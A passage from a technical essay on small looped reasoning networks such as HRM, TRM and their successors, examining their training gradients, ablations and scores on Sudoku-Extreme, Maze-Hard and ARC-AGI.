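Training needs to know how h* moves when the weights change. A small change in w affects the right-hand side in two ways: directly, and through the shift in h* itself. Differentiating both sides gives

dh*/dw = J · dh*/dw + ∂f/∂w

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives ∂f/∂h at the fixed point. It describes how a small change in the state entering a cycle alters the state that comes out. Collecting the terms in dh*/dw gives

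dh*/dw = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂w

where I is the identity matrix. This is an application of the Implicit Function Theorem, which requires f to be continuously differentiable and I − J to be invertible. The formula depends only on the fixed point and not on the route to it, so the program doesn't have to store the earlier states.

The difficulty is the inverse. A Sudoku has 81 cells, and with 512 numbers for each cell, h contains about 41,000 numbers and J about 1.7 billion. If the powers of J shrink towards zero, the inverse equals a Neumann series:

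(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

The first term accounts for the weights' effect in the latest cycle, the second for their effect one cycle earlier, and so on. Wang and colleagues keep only the first term, which leaves

dh*/dw ≈ ∂f/∂w

The same approximation applies to the low-level state within a cycle. Training therefore passes errors back from the answer through the last high-level update and the last low-level update to the input, and treats the results of the segment's other four updates as constants.

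A loop whose state is a single number shows what the approximation discards. Suppose each step replaces h with w·h + 3 and w is 0.5, so the state settles at h* = 6. The one-step gradient is the direct effect ∂f/∂w, which equals h*, or 6. The exact derivative is 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12, so the one-step gradient has the right sign but half the size. If w is 0.9, the state settles at 30, and the one-step gradient is 30, a tenth of the exact derivative of 300. When the state contains many numbers, the missing terms can also change the gradient's direction.

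The approximation works best for loops that converge quickly, but HRM's two-level design is meant to slow convergence. The approximation also assumes that the state has reached a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau considers this unlikely after only four updates, and Ren and Liu found it to be false in practice.

### Training one segment at a time

HRM's training uses deep supervision, which means the program runs one segment on a puzzle, compares the readout with the solution and adjusts the weights before starting the next segment. It passes l and h to that next segment as plain numbers, "detached" from the record of how they were computed. An error in the fifth segment therefore cannot change the weights through the fourth segment's computation. Bansal's maze networks learned in a similar way, from intermediate states that were also detached from the steps that produced them.

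*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) compares this procedure with the training of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise from a random starting picture. Consistency models, a closely related type, learn to turn a picture with any amount of noise directly into the clean one, and HRM similarly learns to turn an unfinished state directly into the finished answer. The main difference is that a diffusion model's training examples contain artificial noise, whereas HRM's unfinished states come from its own earlier segments.

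This explains why the training works better than the fixed-point argument does, because it doesn't require the state to have settled. The last two updates learn to bring whatever state they receive closer to the solution.

Detaching the states also affects what kind of procedure HRM is likely to learn. A solver that searches sometimes makes an assumption that becomes useful only later, when it leads to a contradiction. HRM's training cannot directly reward one segment for setting up a useful contradiction in the next, because it scores each segment only on its own readout. Backtracking across segments could still emerge, since all segments share the same weights and the network learns to improve whatever state it receives, but only as a by-product of learning to give a good answer within the current segment.

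### The halting head

A small output layer, the halting head, reads h at the end of each segment and estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. It learns these estimates through Q-learning, a method for estimating the eventual reward of an action. The reward for stopping is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the larger of the head's two estimates after the next segment, or its estimate for stopping if the limit has been reached.

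During training, HRM stops working on a puzzle when its predicted value for halting exceeds its predicted value for continuing. The training program sometimes sets a random minimum number of segments so that the model tries longer runs. When the model stops on one puzzle, a new one takes its place, so the network sees many more puzzles in the same training time. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that HRM averaged fewer than two segments per puzzle on Sudoku-Extreme.

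On test puzzles, the released code ignores the head and runs all 16 segments. Ge and colleagues changed the code so that the head could stop the loop and tried various thresholds, but running the maximum number of segments gave the best accuracy. Wang and colleagues had found that halting reduced accuracy only slightly and saved a lot of computation. The two results are compatible because the head saves time but does not improve the answers.

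Search needs a criterion for judging answers, and the head provides one by explicitly estimating whether an answer is right. But HRM uses this estimate only to stop the loop or let it continue, and does not feed it back into l or h. Training the head does push h to contain information about correctness in a simple form, which the two blocks could in principle use to drop a bad answer. This does not establish that they do, as Liang's carry loop showed.

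### Three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues compiled Sudoku-Extreme because existing collections were too easy. Simple techniques solve every puzzle in the most widely used one. Even puzzles with only 17 given digits, the fewest that can determine a unique solution, often have direct solutions. The new collection combined about 1.1 million puzzles from these sources with 3.1 million from sets that Sudoku enthusiasts consider very difficult. They put a tenth of the puzzles in the test set, none of which was a training puzzle with only superficial changes, such as swapped digits.

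Difficulty was measured by how often tdoku, a fast conventional solver, had to withdraw a guess. It did so an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 in Sudoku-Bench, a recent collection of handmade puzzles. So tdoku needs to search, but a network with stronger deductive rules might not, as in the four-cell puzzle.

The smaller of the two training sets, also called Sudoku-Extreme, has 1,000 puzzles, and Sudoku-Extreme-Full has 3,831,994. Wang and colleagues augmented the puzzles by swapping digits and rearranging bands of rows, which produces new grids with the same logical structure. Jolicoeur-Martineau followed their set-up and used 1,000 such variants of each puzzle, so "1,000 examples" can mean about a million different grids.

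Maze-Hard consists of 30 × 30 mazes whose shortest route is more than 110 steps long. The training and test sets have 1,000 mazes each, without augmentation. An answer counts as correct only if it is a valid shortest route.

ARC-AGI tests whether a system can infer a rule from a few examples. Each task has two or three demonstration pairs, in which the rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The solver then has two attempts to apply the same rule to a test grid. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025. Researchers can score their own systems on public evaluation tasks, and the organisation behind the benchmark uses hidden tasks to check claims.

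On ARC tasks, a language model receives the demonstration pairs in its prompt and has to work out the rule from them, whereas HRM receives only one input grid and a learned vector that identifies the task and the variant. HRM learns the rule beforehand by training on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks. At test time, it solves up to 1,000 rotated, reflected, shifted or recoloured versions of the test grid. A program then reverses those changes in the outputs and submits the two most common answers. This vote compares candidate answers, but it takes place outside the network.

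### The scores

The table gives the main results from mid-2025, which Jolicoeur-Martineau collected from Wang and colleagues and the ARC leaderboard. The "single-pass transformer" had the same size and training data as HRM but ran its layers only once.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme, 1,000 training puzzles | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
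| Single-pass transformer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |

HRM's Sudoku results are easy to misread because the paper's abstract mentions "only 1000 training samples" and, in the next sentence, "nearly perfect performance" on complex Sudokus. The near-perfect score comes from the model trained on the full set of 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles, HRM solved 55%, which is still remarkable for a network of this size.

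With the full training set, the single-pass transformer scored 16.9%. Making such a transformer wider did not help, and making it deeper raised accuracy only to a plateau well below HRM's. Hard Sudokus therefore seem to need depth, but stacking more separate layers eventually stops helping. This does not show that search is what's missing, because very deep stacks of separate layers are also harder to train, as Sesodia's permutation networks illustrated.

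The language models' zeros on Sudoku and mazes provide little evidence about looped computation in general, because HRM had trained specifically on each type of puzzle, while the language models had to solve them from a prompt. The ARC comparison also soon became outdated. *Less is More*, published in October 2025, listed a score of 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for xAI's Grok 4.

The ARC comparison had another problem. Wang and colleagues took the language models' scores from the official leaderboard, which uses hidden tasks, but HRM's 40.3% was for the public evaluation tasks. A fair comparison needed HRM's score on the hidden tasks.

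### The hidden tasks and the demonstration pairs

In August 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported its own tests of HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Both scores were slightly below o3-mini-high's, but the standard error on 100 tasks is nearly five percentage points, so the gap on ARC-AGI-1 could easily be chance.

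HRM scored about 41% on the public tasks and 32% on the hidden ones. ARC Prize considered this drop to be at the high end of normal variation, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. If HRM had merely overfitted the public tasks, its hidden-set score might have fallen to 10% or less. ARC Prize found the 32% impressive for such a small model, but did not consider the ARC-AGI-2 result meaningful progress.

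HRM was trained on demonstration pairs from 960 tasks: 400 ARC training tasks, 160 tasks from a related collection and the 400 evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize removed everything except the evaluation tasks from the training data, accuracy fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's performance therefore came from training on demonstrations of the same tasks it would have to solve. The training data never included the answers to the test grids, so this was not cheating. But it means that HRM did not learn a general skill of inferring rules and then apply it to new tasks. It can attempt a task only if it has learned an identifying vector for that task during training.

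ARC Prize compares this with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that reproduces the given examples. In HRM, gradient descent adjusts the weights until they implement the rule. ARC Prize's later review of its 2025 competition described a wider group of small networks that work this way, using a method that "directly trains neural weights to represent a task-solving program". If that is right, most of the search for an ARC rule happens during training and little of it in the loop. HRM would then resemble Hubinger's bottle cap in that respect, since the cap is a product of optimization but doesn't optimize anything itself.

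A stronger test would train a separate HRM on each task, so that no model could learn from other tasks. ARC Prize did not run this test, but guessed that HRM would score close to the 21% that Liao and Gu had reached with a system that trains on one task at a time.

Augmentation also mattered, but HRM came close to its maximum score with 300 variants per task instead of 1,000, and came within 4% of it with only 30. The variants were more useful as training data than as extra votes. A model trained on many variants lost relatively little when fewer were used in the final vote, so the external selection among answers does not explain much of the score.

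HRM's developers told ARC Prize that rebuilding the model to take demonstration pairs as input, instead of the identifying vectors, would be a complex engineering problem. They had compared the two approaches in earlier versions and found that demonstrations worked well on larger ARC-like data sets, while the vectors did much better on the small official one. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments. The reply explains why the developers chose the vectors, but it doesn't affect the finding that HRM depends on having trained on the evaluation tasks.

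### Extra segments in training and at test time

The number of segments had one of the largest effects among the components that ARC Prize varied. Raising the limit from one segment to two improved the score by 13 percentage points, and allowing eight doubled the one-segment score. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports an overall increase from 19% to 39%.

These runs changed the number of segments in training and at test time together, so they don't show how much thinking longer at test time helps. ARC Prize then separated the two by training a model with up to 16 segments and testing it with 1, 4, 8 and 16. Even with a single segment at test time, this model scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single segment. Adding segments at test time helped much less. If the model trained with one segment scored 19%, the model trained with 16 must have reached at least 34% on its first segment,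 which leaves only about five points for the other fifteen.

On ARC, then, the loop is mainly useful for training the network. Deep supervision trains the weights to improve many kinds of unfinished state, and the benefit remains when the loop runs only once. Comparing the answers of successive segments cannot have produced those 15 points, because there was only one segment.

Extra computation at test time helps HRM more on Sudoku than on ARC. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the full Sudoku set with a maximum of eight segments and found that its accuracy kept rising when they allowed 16 at test time. They found almost no such gain on ARC, and suggested that ARC solutions need only a few transformations while Sudoku requires longer planning. Ge and colleagues also got their best Sudoku results at the maximum number of segments. An explanation of HRM's ARC score may therefore not apply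 to Sudoku.

Ge and colleagues ask whether HRM is "truly recurrent" or just works as a very deep feedforward network, since it performs so well when it runs the same number of segments on every puzzle. Even if HRM is effectively feedforward, it could still search, because a network with a fixed number of layers could try an answer in its early layers and reject it in later ones.

### How much the hierarchy contributes

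To test the two-level design, ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. The two performed equally well with one segment. HRM did better with more segments, but the gap narrowed again as the number of segments increased further. HRM also does more computation per segment, which may account for some of its lead. The transformer still ran inside the outer loop, so the experiment is not evidence against looping.

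Ge and colleagues got a similar result on Sudoku. They removed the high-level module and its separate state, and expanded the low-level module from four layers to eight. The simpler model did as well as the original or slightly better, and finished training in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) adds a result from Ge's master's thesis. A version of HRM in which each module reused a single layer matched or slightly exceeded the full model on Sudoku with only 7 million weights.

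The number of updates within a segment has a more mixed effect. ARC Prize found that either raising or lowering it made HRM worse on ARC. On Sudoku-Extreme, Jolicoeur-Martineau raised HRM's accuracy from 55.0% to 61.6% by using three cycles of three low-level updates, which doubled the depth of a segment to 48 layers. Deepening segments further, up to 168 layers, made no consistent difference, with scores between 57.5% and 62.3%.

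Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the two modules do take on different roles. They measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a state varies in:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the variance in one direction. If the variance is equal in 50 directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 50. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for the high-level state and 30 for the low-level state. In an untrained HRM, both were close to 41. Wang and colleagues compare this threefold difference with a similar one between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. Training makes the two states different, but the experiments by ARC Prize and by Ge and colleagues suggest that a model can work without this difference and lose little or no accuracy.

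Sapient still uses the label "hierarchical-reasoning" for *HRM-Text-1B*, a later model that generates text. The Tiny Recursive Model, by contrast, dropped the hierarchy.

### What the intermediate answers look like

Wang and colleagues also tried to see how HRM reaches its answers. After each low-level update, they ran the high-level block and the output layer on the current states to get a provisional answer. In mazes, the model seemed to mark several possible routes, remove blocked or inefficient ones and then improve the remaining outline. In ARC tasks, it made small changes that brought the grid steadily closer to the solution. In Sudoku, digits that broke a rule appeared and then disappeared, which Wang and colleagues likened to depth-first search with backtracking. They presented this as a first look and said a definitive account was beyond the paper's scope.

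Ge and Liao describe the same Sudoku pictures differently. They say that rule violations gradually disappear as the loop runs, and they write, "The model isn't guessing and checking; it's genuinely refining."

The pictures fit both descriptions, partly because the output layer has to put a digit in every cell, even when the state favours no digit strongly. Suppose a row already has a 4, and the state of another cell in that row slightly favours 4 over 7 after one update and 7 over 4 after the next. The picture will show a second 4 that appears, clashes with the first and vanishes, although the network may never have used it as an assumption and the clash may not have caused the change. The maze pictures have the same ambiguity as those from Schwarzschild's networks.

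Ge and colleagues were surprised that a well-trained HRM can solve some difficult Sudokus in only two to four segments, whereas people solve them through a long series of deductions. But two to four segments amount to 48 to 96 layers, and each layer can work on all 81 cells at once. That is enough for many rounds of deduction, and perhaps for a few guesses that are later undone, so the small number of segments doesn't rule out either.

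## The Tiny Recursive Model and its successors

In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau, working at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simplified version of HRM. It keeps HRM's segments and deep supervision, but uses one two-layer network in place of the two modules. TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million weights, compared with HRM's 55.0% with 27 million. Other researchers have since varied most parts of the design. Their results suggest that extra passes matter a great deal on Sudoku and much less on ARC.

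### One network and two states

TRM carries two latent states: y holds the current answer in vector form, and z holds everything else the network has worked out. They correspond to HRM's high-level and low-level states. The same network f updates both, and it can tell which one it is updating because only the update of z includes the question x. In training, TRM handles a puzzle as follows:

```
y, z ← fixed starting values
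for each of up to 16 segments:
    for each of T = 3 cycles:
        repeat n = 6 times:  z ← f(x + y + z)
        then once:           y ← f(y + z)
    answer ← readout of y
    q ← halting head's estimate, from y, that the answer is correct
    score answer and q against the solution
    backpropagate through the third cycle only; adjust the weights
    detach y and z
    if q > 0, stop and move to another puzzle
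```

At test time the weights stay fixed, and the program runs all 16 segments. Each segment has three cycles of seven updates, and each update uses two layers, so a segment has an effective depth of 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers. Sixteen segments make 672 layers, compared with HRM's 384.

Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the two states more simply than the analogy with the brain does. Decoding y produces a Sudoku grid close to the solution, while decoding z produces nonsense. On this account, z serves as a chain of thought, and without it the model would have no record of how it reached its current answer.

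TRM also backpropagates through all seven updates of the last cycle, whereas HRM backpropagates through only the last two updates of a segment. TRM's first two cycles need no gradient because they only have to give the third a better starting point. This method doesn't require the state to reach a fixed point. When Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the recursion with a fixed-point solver, training became slower and the results got worse.

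### What the ablations isolate

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of TRM at a time and retrained it on the 1,000 Sudoku puzzles.

| Version | Sudoku-Extreme | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4% | |
| HRM's halting rule | 86.1% | Whether the head must also estimate the value of continuing |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4% | Sharing weights between the two jobs |
| No averaging of weights during training | 79.9% | Stability of training |
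| Four layers, three updates of z per cycle | 79.5% | More weights at a similar depth |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% | Splitting z into parts |
| Self-attention | 74.7% | How cells exchange information |
| Two cycles with two updates of z each | 73.7% | Less recursion |
| One state | 71.9% | Keeping the answer apart from the working |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% | How far back training assigns credit |

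Switching to the one-step gradient lowers TRM's score the most. That version still runs 42 layers per segment, but training backpropagates through only the last two updates, and the score falls almost to HRM's. Most of TRM's advantage over HRM therefore seems to come from the longer gradient rather than the extra depth. A longer gradient also lets training reinforce an early update whose result becomes useful several updates later. Learning to make an assumption and then test it would need this, but so would learning any deduction with several steps.

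The version with less recursion dropped to 73.7%, but this could be because it has 12 layers per segment instead of 42 or because its gradient covers three updates instead of seven. Versions with 72 and 84 layers per segment did not improve on the 42-layer version, scoring 84.2% and 85.8%.

The best Sudoku version of TRM replaces attention, which uses the contents of the cells to decide which ones exchange information, with a multilayer perceptron that mixes positions using fixed learned weights. This probably suits Sudoku because the same cells constrain one another in every puzzle. In mazes, where the connections change from one puzzle to the next, the perceptron version scored 0%. Nearly 13 points of TRM's Sudoku score thus depend on a design that fits the Sudoku grid and has little to do with looping.

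Adding layers made TRM worse, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting on the small set of training puzzles. She suspects that recursion helps because it reduces overfitting by adding depth without adding weights, but says she has no theory to support this.

The smaller differences in the table may be partly noise. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained TRM twice with the same slightly modified recipe. The two runs peaked at 88.4% and 88.1% but finished at 70.0% and 84.6%, because accuracy on test puzzles fell late in training while accuracy on training puzzles kept rising. Since two identical set-ups can finish almost 15 points apart, a gap of a few points between single scores is hard to interpret. The 31-point effect of the gradient is much less likely to be noise.

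### Whether TRM needs two states

Glass and colleagues also dispute the explanation of y and z. They argue that y helps mainly because it changes slowly, and because information can reach the readout only through it, which makes overfitting harder. To test this, they built a model called STRM with a single state s. Leaving out a normalisation step, its update is:

s ← (1 − a)·s + a·f(s + x)

Each component of s has its own rate a. A component with a = 1 keeps only the network's latest output, while one with a = 1/49 averages over many outputs. The readout uses only the slower half of the components.

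STRM scored 91.2% at the end of training, compared with 77.3% for TRM, which has the same number of weights and uses the same amount of computation. When Glass and colleagues removed the averaging, the single-state model reached 99.3% on its training puzzles but only 55.0% on test puzzles. The single state could therefore fit the task, and the low test score came from overfitting. These results are good evidence that the network doesn't need separate states for its answer and its working.

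STRM trained with at most 16 segments, but extra passes at test time still helped. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% with eight segments to 91.2% with 16, 94.8% with 32 and 96.7% with 64. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares HRM, TRM and a related model in one set-up. Glass and colleagues summarise it as concluding that the hierarchy is unnecessary and that the main bottleneck is keeping the recurrent state stable.

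### Maze and ARC scores

TRM with self-attention has 7 million weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that this version solved 85.3% of Maze-Hard, 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2. HRM scored lower on all three. The version without attention scored 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

The maze score probably understates what TRM can do. A maze can have several equally short routes, and the program that made the data set chose among them by a fixed rule. TRM's code creates extra training mazes by rotating or reflecting the originals along with their marked routes. Glass and colleagues point out that a transformed route can break the rule, so the network trains on inconsistent answers. In their tests, accuracy was 84.6% without these variants and 11.7% with them. When they recomputed the route for each variant, TRM reached 94.5% at its best point in training. Part of the benchmark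 therefore measures whether a network has learned an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

### What produces the ARC-AGI-1 score

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, December 2025) examined a trained TRM that ARC Prize had released for verification. The model solved 40.0% of the 400 public evaluation tasks with voting over 1,000 altered versions of each test grid, and 29.25% with one run on the original grid. About a quarter of the score therefore depends on voting, which takes place outside the network.

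Like HRM, TRM receives a learned vector that identifies the task. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced this vector with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero, even with all 1,000 votes. The network has no other indication of which rule to apply, which makes the drop less surprising. The researchers hypothesize that the vector acts as a key that retrieves a program for the task and that the looped network runs this program, but they did not examine the network's internal states.

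They also decoded the answer after each recursion step. This model was trained with four such steps, while the main version of TRM has six. Accuracy with voting was 38.25% after the first step, 40.38% after the second and 40.5% after the fourth, and running the model for six steps did not change it. The second to fourth steps thus gained nine tasks out of 400. If TRM were testing and rejecting candidate answers on ARC, it would have to do nearly all of this within the first step. All these results come from one trained model, but they agree with ARC Prize's finding that extra segments at test time added little for HRM.

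The usual figure of 7 million weights for TRM leaves out the identifying vectors. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) counts about 876,000 of them for ARC-AGI-1, one for each altered version of each task. At 512 numbers each, they add 448 million learned parameters, so most of what TRM learns about ARC could be in this table rather than in the loop. TRM is still very fast. Roye-Azar and colleagues measured 32 milliseconds per grid, against more than four seconds for a language model with 8 billion parameters. This speed makes voting over 1,000 versions practical.

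### Latent overthinking

TRM sometimes loses a correct answer when it runs for longer. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, call this latent overthinking, after the effect that Bansal and colleagues found in maze networks. They ran a TRM with self-attention on Sudoku-Extreme for 72 updates of y, each taking 26 layers. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates (468 layers) and fell to 58.1% by the 72nd (1,872 layers). Of the blank cells that were right at the 36th update, 20.9% switched to a wrong digit at some point during the next 36. Within 36 updates, TRM also lost the solutions to about a fifth of the puzzles it had already solved.

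Bansal's remedy was to supply the input at every pass, but TRM already does this. Li and colleagues instead blame the rule that each new state completely replaces the old one. Their model, InfiLoop, treats the block's output as a candidate c and moves the state only part of the way towards it:

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) · (c(t) − h(t−1))

The step size γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a learned score s(t), which the model computes from the candidate alone:

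γ(t) = e(t) / (β · D(t−1) + e(t)), where e(t) = exp(s(t))

D is a running total of the earlier e values, multiplied by β at every step. In the trained model β is 0.44, so if every candidate had the same score, the step size γ would settle at 0.56. After a long run of equal scores, a candidate that scores two points higher gets a step size of 0.90, and one that scores a point lower gets 0.32. The model calculates γ separately for each grid position.

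The learned scores tracked correctness, although the scorer was trained without labels for which boards were correct. The median score was 7.25 for candidates that decoded to a correct board, 2.75 for those with 20 wrong cells and −0.58 for those with 33. The average step size was about 0.40 before InfiLoop solved a puzzle, rose to 0.91 at the update that solved it and then fell to 0.56. Every puzzle that InfiLoop solved in the comparison was still solved 36 updates later.

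InfiLoop comes closer to the definition of search than TRM does, because an internal score affects how much of each candidate it keeps. But it blends the candidates into one running state instead of keeping them separate. The score might also reflect how settled a state looks rather than which rule a board breaks. To test how much the score matters, Li and colleagues trained a version in which every candidate counts equally. At 1,872 layers, this version still solved 84.1% of puzzles, compared with 90.9% for the full model.

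Li and colleagues report headline results of 97.9% on Sudoku-Extreme, 87.4% on Maze-Hard, 49.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2. However, their study of depth gives 92.4% on Sudoku at 3,744 layers and 92.74% at 24,960, and they do not explain the difference from the headline figure. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) reports 92.29% for InfiLoop after 16 loops, so a figure near 92% looks more reliable than 97.9%. Li and colleagues also claim that InfiLoop keeps improving beyond 20,000 effective steps, counting each layer as a step. It does improve, but increasing the depth nearly sevenfold raised accuracy by only a third of a percentage point.

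Overthinking does not affect every TRM either. Li and colleagues trained another TRM with the published recipe. It scored 73.6% in their main comparison and, at 24,960 layers, 83.65% on a sample of test puzzles. Krishna and colleagues also found large gains from running TRM for 512 steps. Whether extra passes ruin answers or correct them seems to depend on the particular trained network.

### Feeding the readout back

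TRM receives the vector y, but never the answer decoded from it. In *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026) tested whether the decoded answer could help. While a trained model is still uncertain, their method uses its current digit probabilities to push apart the latent vectors of blank cells whose predictions differ. This raised one TRM's Sudoku accuracy from 68.4% to 74.2% without retraining.

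On Sudoku, the disturbance itself seems to help, regardless of what the draft contains. When Kamiya and colleagues also tried pushing all blank cells apart equally, whatever their predictions, TRM scored 74.7%. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model benefits from inspecting its draft.

The method did not improve TRM on mazes, where the model was already confident in 71 of its 72 wrong answers, so the feedback was mostly inactive. It also made no consistent difference on ARC-AGI-1. In an ARC-AGI-1 sample with equal numbers of successes and failures, 45 of the 97 confident final answers were wrong. A settled, confident state is therefore a poor sign of correctness on these tasks.

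### Random steps and parallel runs

TRM is deterministic, so running it again on the same puzzle gives the same answer. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) added random noise to the latent state at every segment, ran many copies in parallel, and chose the answer that the halting head rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.28% to 98.75% without retraining.

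Extra runs helped more than extra depth on a collection of pencil puzzles that includes Sudoku and several other grid logic games. An ordinary run of 16 segments solved 62.6% of the puzzles. A single run of 1,600 segments solved 69.4%, while 100 noisy runs of 16 segments, which need the same amount of computation, solved 89.8%.

The halting head's estimates were a good guide to which runs were correct. On a separate set of puzzles, at least one of the 100 runs was correct for 96.0% of the puzzles. Choosing the run with the head's highest estimate solved 94.6%, while choosing the most common answer solved 86.2%. The combined system clearly searches, because it generates candidates, rates them and keeps the best. But the program outside the network supplies the variety and makes the selection, and only the rating comes from the model. If TRM already searched well within a single run, the noisy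 copies should have added much less.

Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, made randomness part of training. Their model, GRAM, first computes an ordinary update u of its high-level state, then adds noise:

h = u + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(u) and variance σ²(u)

The model learns both μ and σ, so the noise can push the state in a useful direction as well as scatter it. Training adds a second noise source, which receives the correct answer as input, to teach the model which directions are useful. The training objective rewards right answers and penalises differences between the two noise distributions. At test time, the model uses only the first source, which does not receive the answer.

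GRAM can produce several answers to a puzzle that has more than one, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A deterministic loop with a fixed starting state always gives the same answer. Baek and colleagues report that GRAM also beats HRM and TRM on Sudoku-Extreme with just one run per puzzle, so this gain cannot come from comparing runs. They suggest that noise in training works like extra data because it exposes the model to many different states for each puzzle. GRAM also beats both models on ARC, but the usual vote over 1,000 altered grids already combines many runs there.

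Several other methods now solve nearly all of Sudoku-Extreme. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) describes a model trained to remove noise from an answer. The model scored 74.5% with eight steps and 97.9% with 128. Glass and colleagues cite a score of 99.90% for a related denoising model. With scores this high, accuracy alone can no longer separate good methods on this benchmark.

### Generating text with TRM

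TRM fills in a whole grid at once, whereas language models write one symbol at a time. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) adapted TRM to write one symbol at a time and tested it on copying, reversing and adding short strings. It got 10–12% of characters right on each task. An ordinary transformer that used the same number of blocks and a Universal Transformer both scored 100% on copying and reversing. On addition, the ordinary transformer scored 80% and the Universal Transformer 66%.

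A network that cannot learn to copy ten characters has probably failed to train, so these scores are weak evidence about the value of recursion. Rauba and colleagues also had to reset y and z at every call to stop information from leaking between stretches of text. This removed the state that TRM normally carries from one segment to the next, which deep supervision depends on heavily. A simpler loop with two states and no inner cycle did well in the same tests.

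### Where ARC scores stand

CHARM, which Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026, has the highest ARC scores of any small recursive model. The table gives scores on the public evaluation tasks with two attempts per task. The scores for the Universal Reasoning Model, a four-layer looped transformer from late 2025, come from Zhao and colleagues' own run of its code.

| System | Weights in the network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
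|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 49.1% | 13.6% |
| STRM | 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 14 million | 61.8% | 18.2% |
| CHARM | 14 million | 84.0% | 46.7% |

CHARM's lead comes mostly from data. For ARC-AGI-1, Zhao and colleagues used an existing set of handwritten programs that generate new examples of each training task. For ARC-AGI-2, they had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write such programs for all 1,000 training tasks, then checked the output. With the same training budget, the new examples doubled CHARM's ARC-AGI-2 score, from 18.6% to 37.2%. The rest of the lead comes from longer training. The small network's success therefore depends partly on a large language model that could turn ARC rules into code, though that model was used only on training tasks.

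CHARM also shrinks the table of identifying vectors to a fifteenth of its size, and slightly improves accuracy, by building most of each vector from separate parts for the task, the rotation or reflection, and the colours. Learning a new task then takes fewer resources. Starting from a model trained on ARC-AGI-1, Zhao and colleagues froze the network and learned 512 numbers for each new task from its demonstration pairs. The model then solved 39.7% of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-2 training tasks and 10.8% of the public evaluation tasks. So the frozen loop can apply some rules it did not train on, but gradient descent still has to find the vector that selects each rule.

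Once trained, CHARM can skip most of its loops with little loss of accuracy. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* tests a shortcut that predicts a late state of the loop and finishes from there, using about as much compute as two loops. With this shortcut, a version of CHARM scored 35.14% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 35.97% using all 16 loops, and TRM lost only half a percentage point on mazes. On Sudoku, however, InfiLoop fell from 92.29% to 71.53%.

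These papers are a poor guide to how small models compare with frontier language models. In October 2026, Li and colleagues were still comparing InfiLoop with DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. The best of these scored 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. When TRM appeared, Jolicoeur-Martineau already listed much higher scores for systems built on xAI's Grok 4, the best of which reached 79.6% and 29.4%. CHARM also scores higher than those Grok 4 systems, but they are more than a year old, so its lead does not extend to current frontier models.

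The tests also differ. Like HRM, CHARM has trained on the demonstration pairs that a language model only reads in its prompt, and its scores are for public tasks rather than hidden ones. Public scores can also be hard to reproduce. When Li and colleagues ran the TRM that ARC Prize released for ARC-AGI-2, it scored 4.6% rather than the reported 7.8%.

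## How the puzzle models reach a solution

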